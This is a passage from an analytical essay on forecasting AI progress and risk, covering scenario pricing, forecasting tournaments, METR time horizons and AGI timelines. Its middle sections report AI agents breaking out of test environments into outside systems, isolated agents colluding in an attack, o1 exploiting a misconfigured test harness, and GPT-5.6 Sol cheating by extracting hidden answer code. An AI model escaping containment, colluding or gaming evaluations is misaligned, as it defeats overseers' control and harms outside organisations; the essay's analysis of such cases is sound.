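*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for the low figures. People may not think of causes that they can't see on the page (availability). They may file an ignition fault under "other engine problems" when the ignition branch is missing (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). Each explanation suggests a different remedy. A forecaster could list causes before looking at anyone else's list, define the categories precisely, or tell readers that the list is incomplete.

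Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general account in 1994, which they called support theory. It holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. A description *A* has some amount of support, *s*(*A*), which reflects the evidence that comes to mind when someone reads it. The judged probability of *A* rather than an alternative *B* is

*s*(*A*)/(*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

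The central assumption is that spelling out the parts of an event can increase its support but not reduce it. In one experiment, people judged that 58% of deaths in the United States were due to natural causes. Others attributed 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attacks and 33% to other natural causes, for a total of 73%.

A forecaster who lists things that might delay AGI, such as a war, a chip shortage, a treaty and a lack of training data, will therefore tend to find late dates more likely than before. Listing possible breakthroughs will do the same for early dates. Spelling out both sides in similar detail and making the probabilities add up to 100% partly corrects this. Dividing a success into steps that must all go well can have the opposite effect, making the success seem less likely than it is. Ten steps with a 90% chance each give a 35% chance overall, so someone who keeps adding steps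 can make almost any project look hopeless.

Stories can also mislead forecasters, because adding a detail to a story can't make it more probable but often makes it sound more probable. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people read about Linda, who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Professional forecasters made the same mistake in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. Another group gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension, although that is only one of the ways a suspension could happen.

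Someone who writes scenarios to find missing events may thus end up giving those scenarios too much probability.

### Separating the story from the price

Carpenter and colleagues propose that writers produce a detailed story of a catastrophe and that insurance underwriters, or others with similar experience, estimate how likely it is and what it would cost. The organisers add the results to what they know from real incidents, publish the new total and commission another story. Each round moves an event from the unimagined class to the imagined class, and some imagined events are later observed. In the model, events never move back because nobody is assumed to forget them.

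A story in this scheme is a chain of steps taken by people, machines or nature, with enough context for an outsider to judge how severe the damage would be. Ideally, it includes at least one point where a different action would have prevented the damage. In one of the paper's examples, terrorists attack the New York subway with a nerve agent that an AI system helped design. Laying out the steps suggests where the authorities might intervene, for instance by monitoring what people ask the AI system or checking laboratories' supplies.

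The losses follow a compound Poisson process, a standard model in insurance. Catastrophes of a given type arrive at random, at a constant average rate of λ per year, and each causes a loss, *Z*, drawn from the same distribution. If *N*(*t*) catastrophes have happened by time *t*, the total loss is

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_*N*(*t*)

If events happen λ times a year on average and the average loss is ξ, the expected loss per year is λξ. For observed events, an analyst estimates λ by dividing the number of events by the number of years, and ξ by averaging the losses. For imagined events, the underwriters supply both numbers. The analyst averages the estimates from stories about the same type of catastrophe, then adds up the different types. The sum of the observed and imagined parts is the "process-knowable" estimate, meaning everything the process can reveal.

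Suppose AI accidents have happened twice a year and cost $10 million each, so the expected loss based on observed accidents is $20 million a year. Underwriters then give an imagined type of accident a 1% chance per year (λ) and a cost of $5 billion (ξ), which adds $50 million a year. An analyst who uses only observed losses misses all of the added $50 million. An analyst who picks up a share π of the imagined risk through casual speculation misses (1 − π)λξ, which is $40 million if π is 20%.

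The effect on the spread is much larger. If each type of accident always costs the same amount, including the imagined accident raises the standard deviation of yearly losses from about $14 million to about $500 million. An insurer that based its reserves on the observed record could cover its losses in most years, but the large accident would ruin it.

Carpenter and colleagues call the shortfall a bias, but they measure it against the process-knowable estimate, not the true risk. Their comparison favours speculation because they assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. If the true chance of the $5 billion accident were 0.1%, the true total would be $25 million a year, much closer to the observed-only figure of $20 million than to the speculative figure of $70 million. Compared with ignoring an imagined risk, including it brings the expected loss closer to the truth only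 if the estimate for that risk is less than twice its true value. Underestimates therefore always help, but vivid stories tend to produce overestimates, and large ones do harm.

The case for keeping writers and underwriters independent is that a single exaggerated scenario could push the estimated risk past the point at which a regulator would ban or delay a technology. If both groups share the same fears, an analyst who never heard the story may make the better decision. Independent underwriters can accept that an event would be terrible and still judge it very unlikely. The paper assumes that they grow more sceptical as the story grows more extreme, but offers no evidence that real underwriters do. Underwriters also have to read the story, so its vividness can still sway them even if they don't share the author's attachment to it.

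The precedent for the scheme is the US Treasury's terrorism insurance programme, the source of the imagined car bomb in Atlanta. The Treasury specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Insurers can then estimate their losses because they know which buildings and workers they cover nearby. But the Treasury mainly asks them for losses, not for the chance that the bomb goes off, which is harder to estimate for an unprecedented event. Its scenarios are also mostly local, whereas some of the feared AI catastrophes would spread across the world.

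The model also treats catastrophes as independent, though one new hacking method could lead to a series of attacks, and a power failure could spread to transport and finance. It requires the average loss to be finite, which rules out the case that made Weitzman's theorem troubling. By design, it leaves out harm that builds up slowly. Scenario writers may prefer events that are dramatic or familiar. A misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might choose actions that nobody had written about. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, though this would mean sharing less with other analysts.

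However much people speculate, some events will remain unimagined, and the model gives no estimate of their probability. Carpenter and colleagues note that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident about what is left. They also haven't shown that the scheme works in practice, and they think the best way to find out is to try it.

### A search that a small team can carry out

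The scheme estimates losses, but a similar division of work can improve a forecast of progress, as long as the team looks for surprises in both directions:

1. Write down what the forecast assumes, including things that seem too obvious to mention, such as that companies can keep buying advanced chips.
2. Ask what would break each assumption, and whether the break would make the outcome earlier or later, larger or smaller.
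3. Write a short scenario for each important break, and check at every step how governments, companies and the public would react.
4. Give people who did not write the scenarios a one-line description of each type of event and ask for its probability. Show them the full story only afterwards, when asking about its effects.
5. Keep some probability for events that are not on the list.
6. Stop when further scenarios no longer change the forecast enough to affect a decision.

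The one-line description in step 4 helps keep vivid detail from distorting the estimate. It also makes the question answerable, because it describes a type of event. A bomb on a particular corner on a particular morning has a probability close to zero, so it is more useful to estimate the chance of any event of that type.

In an invented example, a measure of AI ability has doubled every six months. If the trend continues, it will be 16 times higher in two years. A model based on this trend gives a 5% chance that the measure grows less than eightfold in that time ("slow"), a 5% chance that it grows more than 32-fold ("fast"), and a 90% chance of something in between. The model assumes that chips stay available, that developers are still allowed to train larger models, that people continue to do most of the research, and that training methods improve at the usual pace.

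The table gives made-up probabilities for breaks in those assumptions. Each case is counted only under the break with the largest effect, so the rows don't overlap.

| What happens within two years | Probability | Slow, if so | Fast, if so |
|---|---|---|---|
| A war or embargo cuts off advanced chips | 4% | 80% | 0% |
| Governments or developers halt large training runs for a year or more | 8% | 70% | 0% |
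| AI systems greatly speed up AI research | 8% | 0% | 60% |
| An unusually large advance in training methods | 5% | 0% | 50% |
| Something not on the list | 7% | 30% | 30% |
| None of these | 68% | 5% | 5% |
| **Overall** | **100%** | **14%** | **13%** |

The overall chances of slow and fast growth are averages of the chances in each row, weighted by the row's probability. The search doesn't change the middle of the forecast, but it more than doubles the chance of an extreme result on either side. If the team had listed only the two obstacles and moved the 13% for faster research and better methods into "none of these", the chance of slow growth would have been 15% and the chance of fast growth 6%. Searching for only one kind of surprise can therefore skew a forecast without any new evidence.

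The table can also count the same event twice. Researchers found new training methods throughout the years used to fit the trend, so the six-month doubling time already reflects ordinary advances. The row for training methods should include only advances larger than any in that period.

The 7% for unlisted events is a judgement, and the fault-tree results suggest that most people would set it too low. The team can check by showing the pricing group the list without the row about chips. If the group still gives 7% to "something not on the list", it has probably not thought hard about what might be missing.

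Deciding when to stop is harder than step 6 suggests. Carpenter and colleagues would continue as long as the benefits of another round, including better estimates, ideas for prevention and the value of keeping options open, outweigh the time and resources it takes. Applying this rule is difficult because someone has to estimate the value of a scenario that nobody has thought of yet. Carpenter and colleagues expect the benefits to be greatest in the early rounds if ordinary analysts gradually improve without formal speculation. Returns may also diminish within one category, because analysts learn less from a second car-bomb story than from the first.

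Two teams working separately can roughly estimate how many types of event are missing, using a method ecologists developed to count animals. Suppose one team lists 20 types, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's types, so its 15 are probably about half of all the types, which puts the total at about 30. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are missing. The true number is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to think of, and overlook, the same events.

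### The agent incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got into outside organisations' systems during tests. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated one of the cases and found that agents that should have been isolated from each other had communicated and joined in the same attack. How much of this had people described beforehand?

The general idea was old, since writers on AI risk had debated for years whether developers could keep an AI system "boxed", with no access to the outside world. They usually imagined a superhuman system talking or hacking its way out, not a commercial product that developers had connected to the internet themselves. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, came closer. In it, a company's safety team concludes in early 2027 that its newest model could hack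 into other servers and copy itself onto them if it escaped.

An analyst in 2025 also had at least one recorded case of a closely related event. In September 2024, OpenAI described a hacking exercise for its model o1 in which the target computer failed to start. The model found a badly configured part of the test system and used it to get the answer. It reached only the machine running the test, but it had gone outside the exercise its designers intended.

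Carpenter and colleagues published their paper in December 2025, shortly before the incidents, so it is a useful check on what a search for catastrophes was finding at the time. The paper mentions autonomous systems that act unpredictably outside human oversight. That fits what happened, but it would fit almost any accident involving an AI agent. Its four examples of catastrophe are more specific: disrupted transport, compromised power grids, new pathogens and unauthorised control of weapons. None of them starts with a safety test that harms somebody outside the company. The paper discusses safety tests as a way to discover dangers, not as a source of them, and warns that they can find only what evaluators think to look for.

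Shevlane and colleagues had warned in 2023 that developers could not fully anticipate how a model would behave among other agents. That warning is a reason to expect surprises, but it doesn't describe the cooperation between agents.

None of these works gave a probability that an agent would get out of a test by a certain date, so nobody can score them for calibration. One LessWrong contributor did give a probability on a related question, a more than 50% chance that people would come to see the first slightly smarter-than-human AI systems as relatively safe and highly controllable. Developers could then experiment on them extensively without worrying much about a catastrophic response. The 2026 incidents are evidence somewhat against the claim about control, but they don't refute the forecast, because they were not catastrophic and people disagree about whether today's systems are smarter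 than humans in the relevant sense.

People could therefore have imagined the incidents beforehand. Someone who had listed "the test environment will contain the agent" as an assumption and asked what would break it could have pointed to a configuration error and cited the o1 case. That would have been reason enough to check every test's connections to the outside. Predicting that isolated agents would find each other and cooperate would have been much harder. But a fair test of foresight also has to count the described scenarios that never happened, since someone who describes enough disasters will eventually describe one that occurs.

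### Missing what others had already written

Lukas Gloor, who writes about AI risk, has described several developments that he thinks he could have foreseen with a little more effort. During the Covid pandemic, he overestimated how much worse countries without lockdowns would do, because he hadn't allowed for people choosing to stay at home once they read about crowded hospitals and knew someone who was ill. He also failed to predict that a product like ChatGPT would bring AI risk to wide public attention. Nor did he predict that companies would connect early general-purpose systems to the internet long before they were superhuman, which made much of the debate about boxing (keeping an AI isolated from the outside world) irrelevant.

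In each case he had followed one trend closely and left the rest of the world as it was. The result was an implausible picture in which hospitals overflowed while restaurants stayed full. Gloor suggests checking forecasts for this kind of inconsistency, and thinks that writing a detailed scenario makes it easier to notice. The same check applies to the invented trend above. If AI ability grew 16-fold in two years, governments and the public would be unlikely to react as they do now, so the chance that somebody halts large training runs depends partly on how fast AI ability grows.

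Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI risk, replied that he had expected something like this all along. In 2015 he and Roman Yampolskiy had argued that financial incentives would push companies to release increasingly capable systems instead of keeping them confined. Another reader had bought a book in which Sotala made a similar point, but had not read as far as chapter 22, where it appeared. A forecaster can therefore fail to imagine an event that is already described in print, and in such cases searching the literature may help more than further brainstorming.

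Gloor acknowledges that hindsight may be misleading him. He thinks it would have been unfair to expect anyone in the early days of the AI risk debate to foresee ChatGPT's effect on the public. But he also thinks, again with hindsight, that the effect became foreseeable at some point between the releases of GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020.

Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth measured this effect in the 1970s. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, they asked students to estimate the probabilities of various outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterwards they asked the same students to recall their estimates. If students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) includes hindsight among the better-known errors of judgement, along with overconfidence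 and the failure to recognise missing information, but adds that listing such errors is not very useful.

A dated record is more useful because nobody has to rely on memory. A team that carries out the search above can store its list, its probabilities, the size of its remainder, and a rule for deciding whether a later event matches an entry. Without such a rule, "an AI agent behaves unexpectedly" will look like a successful prediction of whatever goes wrong. The list should also include the ideas the team rejected as too unlikely, since people are most likely to misremember those after they come true.

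## Checking forecasts against the record of AI progress

Some forecasters have published predictions about AI with specific dates, so others can grade them. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers.

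The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probability that each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved. Three of the four questions were about benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages. The fourth was when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

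| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The Olympiad result is weak evidence on its own, but the averages are more informative. Suppose each figure is the chance that AI would do at least as well as it did. Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures would be spread evenly between 0% and 100% and average about 50%. If the four results were independent, such a forecaster would average 9.7% or less about once in 1,000 attempts, and 24.6% or less about once in 25.

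The four results were not independent, however, because better language models raised all the scores. If the results were perfectly correlated, they would count as one, and a well-calibrated forecaster would see a figure of 9.7% or less about one time in ten. The evidence that superforecasters expected too little progress is therefore between weak and very strong, depending on how correlated the four outcomes were. The averages also leave out the tournament's other questions about AI progress.

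Both groups, however, overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

Superforecasters expected less change than the experts did on all six of these questions. This made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups scored almost the same. The results are therefore poor evidence that forecasters underestimate change in general, though they suggest that many people underestimated it in AI.

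### Did the trend fail, or the people?

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants' forecasts with two simple rules. One predicted that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the "no change" rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

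The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. "No change" matched or beat individual forecasters overall, even though it must have failed on the four AI outcomes in the table, which all required large improvements. A rule's success across all 38 questions is therefore weak evidence that it works for AI, and it doesn't show that the forecasters should have trusted the trend there.

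The MATH benchmark offers a better test because its creators published their own extrapolation. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger models scored only slightly higher. They calculated that, if this pattern continued, a model would need about 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to score 40%, a size they called impractical. In June 2022, Google's Minerva scored about 50% with 540 billion parameters, or roughly 5 × 10^11. Google had trained it on a large collection of technical text and had it work through problems step by step. The extrapolation varied model size but held methods fixed, so it did not account for the gains from these changes.

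Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, had asked professional forecasters about the same benchmark in mid-2021, when the best score was about 7%. Their central forecast for June 2022 was about 13%. They expected much faster progress than the extrapolation from model size implied, but still far less than occurred. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the result fell in the far right tail of their predicted distributions. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, but progress on another benchmark in the contest, which tested whether image classifiers could withstand deliberate tampering, was somewhat slower than they expected.

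*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters underestimated progress again in Steinhardt's follow-up contest for 2023. Accounts differ on which group did worst. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says the experts were further off than the forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says the superforecasters from Hypermind, a prediction company, did worst, and that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year while superforecasters had not. It ranks Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the public forecasting site Metaculus as the best calibrated. The contests are therefore better evidence that forecasts of these benchmarks were too low than of which group forecasts best.

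Extrapolation has a better record for quantities with a longer history. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, points out that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable but long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been very regular. Most AI benchmarks don't last long enough to show such a pattern. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI systems soon reach the top of a new benchmark, and researchers then replace it with a harder one whose scores can't be compared with the old ones.

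METR designed its time horizon measure to put models released years apart on one scale, which gives forecasters a trend to extend. METR combined sets of mostly software tasks that take skilled people anywhere from one second to eight hours or more, then estimated the length of task that each model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

### Forecasts of the latest models

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon on record was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median forecast for the longest horizon any model would reach by the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

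These medians were close to the long-run trend and much further from the faster recent one. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year. If they kept doubling every six and a half months, the record of 1.5 hours in April 2026 would reach about 3.7 hours by the end of December. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, so the record had risen 3.6-fold in a little over eight months. Another rise of that size by the end of 2026 would take it to 5.4 hours.

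On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median and nearly reached the experts' and superforecasters' medians, with more than seven months of the year left. A chart published in November by the writer Ramez Naam shows the same model at about four hours, which would exceed all three medians. The experts' and superforecasters' medians were probably too low, but following the recent trend would have helped more than ignoring trends.

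In a survey that ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* calls this a sign that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. However, a quarter of the superforecasters surveyed expected at least 60% by 2030.

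The forecast did miss, but the miss is less dramatic than four years of progress in a few weeks. A reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% meant solving five of them. Earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time. If ten such models took the test and their luck was independent, the best of them would solve five or more about 39% of the time. A record score is the highest of many attempts, so chance tends to push it up. A forecaster predicting a record on a small test should allow for this as well as for progress.

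The same question of noise arises with a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR. In January 2026 the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra thought progress might have sped up, so she set her median forecast higher, at 24 hours. She gave an 80% chance that the figure would stay below 40 hours. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too low and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure them.

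Cotra's forecast had not failed yet, because 12 hours is less than 24. The February estimate also had a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range includes the long-run trend, which would have taken the record from five hours to about six and a half by then. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs tasks a model fails if it is to put an upper limit on the model's ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. Cotra gives a better reason than the 12-hour figure for changing her mind. Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours.

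The question may never get a clear answer. In June, METR (2026) began measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The horizon is longer if a cheated task counts as a success than if it counts as a failure, so two people could grade the same forecast differently. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on just five tasks, chosen to show how much the model might speed up AI research. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the title of METR's next update on such models that their abilities were "getting harder to measure".

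AI systems have also begun to make forecasts, and a simple trend has predicted their improvement well so far. ForecastBench compares the accuracy of AI models with that of superforecasters. In 2025 its operators projected from a linear trend that the models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a wide range of uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several entries are now statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The margins of error are wide, so this result does not show that the entries and the superforecasters are equally accurate.

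Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so improving AI systems are being compared with fixed human scores. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The institute has planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should test the claim properly.

### Forecasts that came too early

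The best-known forecasting errors in AI are predictions that progress would come much sooner than it did. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. These examples show that experts who understand a technology well can be wrong by decades about how fast it will improve. They don't show how often early researchers were too optimistic, because people repeat the most embarrassing predictions and forget the cautious ones.

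*AI 2027*, a recent scenario in which AI progress speeds up as AI systems take over more of the research, includes numbers that others can check. By August 2025, readers of *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, were comparing it with new results. One noted that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, was about 75%, while the scenario had 85% by the end of that month. Another pointed to a line on one of its charts that reached an 80% time horizon of four hours at the end of 2025; GPT-5 had just reached 25 minutes.

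The record was still only 1.5 hours in April 2026, well below the scenario's forecast. It was nevertheless above the long-run trend, which would have taken GPT-5's 25 minutes to about an hour by then. The comparison is rough because METR revised its set of tasks in the meantime, but it suggests that the scenario was right to predict faster progress than the trend, though it overestimated how much faster. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, reached a similar verdict when it graded its predictions for 2025 early in 2026. It estimated that the quantities it could measure had advanced at roughly two-thirds of the scenario's pace, though many of the events described had happened more or less on time.

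By late 2026, one measure that matters greatly to the scenario had moved the other way. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on METR's report, puts this several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Many forecasters had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

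The cause of the acceleration is in dispute. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that rising spending and other inputs seem to explain much of it, but their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. If spending is the main cause, progress could slow when investors stop increasing it, and a forecaster who checks only the speed of progress would not notice that the scenario was right for the wrong reason.

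The median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of the first general AI system also moved later by more than a year between early 2025 and 2026. A forecast date can move later without any bad news about AI, although people sometimes take such a change to mean that the earlier forecast was too optimistic.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving in every future year. If a year passes without AGI, the median wait stays the same, so the passage of time alone moves the median date a year later. If the median date doesn't move, the forecaster must have raised their estimate of AGI's chances in the years ahead. Under the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, the median wait equals the time already passed, so a year without AGI adds a year to the wait and moves the median date two years later, from 2096 to 2098.

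A revised date also can't be graded until the event happens or the date passes. The movement on Metaculus shows that the forecasters changed their minds, but it isn't evidence of which of their two dates was better.

### From test scores to real work

These results are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because most of them reflect the same improvements in language models. Farmer and Lafond could check their forecast ranges against 53 technologies with separate histories, whereas AI forecasters have many measures of what is largely one technology, and only a few years of data.

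The choice of benchmarks also affects the direction of the errors. Researchers create benchmarks that current models do badly on and that they expect later models to do better on. A test on which no model could improve for twenty years would attract little attention, and nobody would hold a forecasting contest about it. Scores on a new test also start near zero, so they have much more room to rise than to fall. A record of underestimates on such tests therefore exaggerates how often people underestimate AI progress in general. It still counts as evidence against the forecasters in these contests, who knew which benchmarks they were predicting and could have allowed for these effects.

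Tests also favour tasks with a clear goal and a definite result, because a computer has to be able to mark the answers. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several ways METR's tasks differ from ordinary jobs, most of which METR acknowledges. The tasks involve no other people or AI agents, rarely require a worker to save a scarce resource, and seldom penalise mistakes. Witkin also argues that METR judged the tasks' length from the times of a small and biased sample of people. If so, every figure in hours could be wrong by some factor, though the trend would still hold if that factor stayed the same.

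A model that can finish a day's programming on a test is more likely to be useful to a programmer than one that can manage only a minute's, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace a large share of workers. But the gap between performance on tests and usefulness at work is large. Second Thoughts points out that by 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

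In late 2026, OpenAI and Google reported how often AI systems completed tasks of various lengths for their own staff. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these data to calculate an 80% time horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from general capability scores to METR's scale gave horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. The original *AI 2027* scenario implied horizons more than 100 times as long as those Naam calculated. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either kind of projection.

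Part of the difference comes from how people measure a task's length. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the field can be up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full factor of ten would leave the projections three or four times too long, and the scenario more than ten times too long. The researchers who set the tasks at OpenAI also sometimes gave vague or impossible instructions. Naam's figure for OpenAI already includes an adjustment for that, but its size is uncertain.

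*AI 2027* made its forecast on METR's scale and warned that real work might be different. Naam's comparison is therefore a weak test of whether the paper predicted the scale correctly, but a much better test of whether the scale can be read as a measure of useful work. On current evidence, an AI rated at "four hours" falls well short of taking over half a day of a researcher's job. Predicting AI's effects also requires estimating how ability on tests translates into work, which introduces further error.

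AI can do useful work inside an AI company without coming close to transforming society. Some of the tournament's next questions, which resolve in 2030, are closer to that subject, such as the share of people in rich countries who are in the labour force and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. The people who did best on the first 38 questions may not be right about the larger ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks, so the results so far give little reason to trust either the most worried participants or the least worried.

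## Forecasting when transformative AI will arrive

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster has to choose a starting value, a growth rate and a level that counts as arrival. Many recent attempts use METR's time horizon. In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Suppose the target is a working month. METR's Megan Kinniment counts that as 167 hours, according to 張 (2025), in *美智庫：AI模型每7個月能力翻倍 失控恐瓦解民主*. To get there, the horizon has to double about 3.4 times:

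log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4

The date then depends on how long each doubling takes.

| Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours | Date, counting from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | March 2027 |
| 131 days | 15 months | July 2027 |
| 165 days | 18 months | November 2027 |
| 207 days | 23 months | April 2028 |

The 89-day figure comes from models released since 2024, and 207 days is close to the seven months that METR first reported for the whole record. The two middle figures cover models released since 2023, but METR calculated them from different sets of tasks. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set, its estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. The AI systems had not changed, but the steeper trend reaches a working month about four months earlier.

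The starting value is also uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 95% range of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. That range spans 3.5 doublings, slightly more than it takes to get from 16 hours to a working month. METR regards any value above 16 hours as unreliable because its tasks are too easy for the newest models. When Metavert read the file on October 6, the last logged update was from May 8, so a forecaster who extends this trend in late 2026 is starting from a value that METR could barely measure in the spring.

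### Which horizon is enough?

An AI system that can finish a month-long programming task half the time is not necessarily AGI, and nobody knows what time horizon would amount to AGI. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts an easier milestone, the Automated Coder. An AI company has reached this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo had assumed that this would take an 80% horizon of three years. In April 2026 he cut the requirement to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his median date for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

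Reducing the requirement by a factor of three removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months of progress at Kokotajlo's new rate of four months per doubling. The longest 80% horizon that April was 1.5 hours, so it had to double 10.4 times to reach a working year of about 2,000 hours. Steady doublings alone would take until autumn 2029 to get there, more than a year after his median.

Much of the difference comes from assuming that growth will be faster than exponential, which means that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than its predecessor, the horizon reaches a working year after 27 months, in mid-2028. The doubling times then form a series with a finite sum:

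4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 40 months

If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite in August 2029, slightly before steady doublings would bring it to one year. The main argument for some acceleration is that a system able to do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doublings never reach. This argument doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or how strong it is, and a few years of noisy data can't easily distinguish a 10% shortening from none.

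Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge both problems. They now give more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. With no help from AI the factor is 1, so they extrapolate the excess above 1. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the uplift needed for an Automated Coder at 20, and the doubling time of the excess at five months. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

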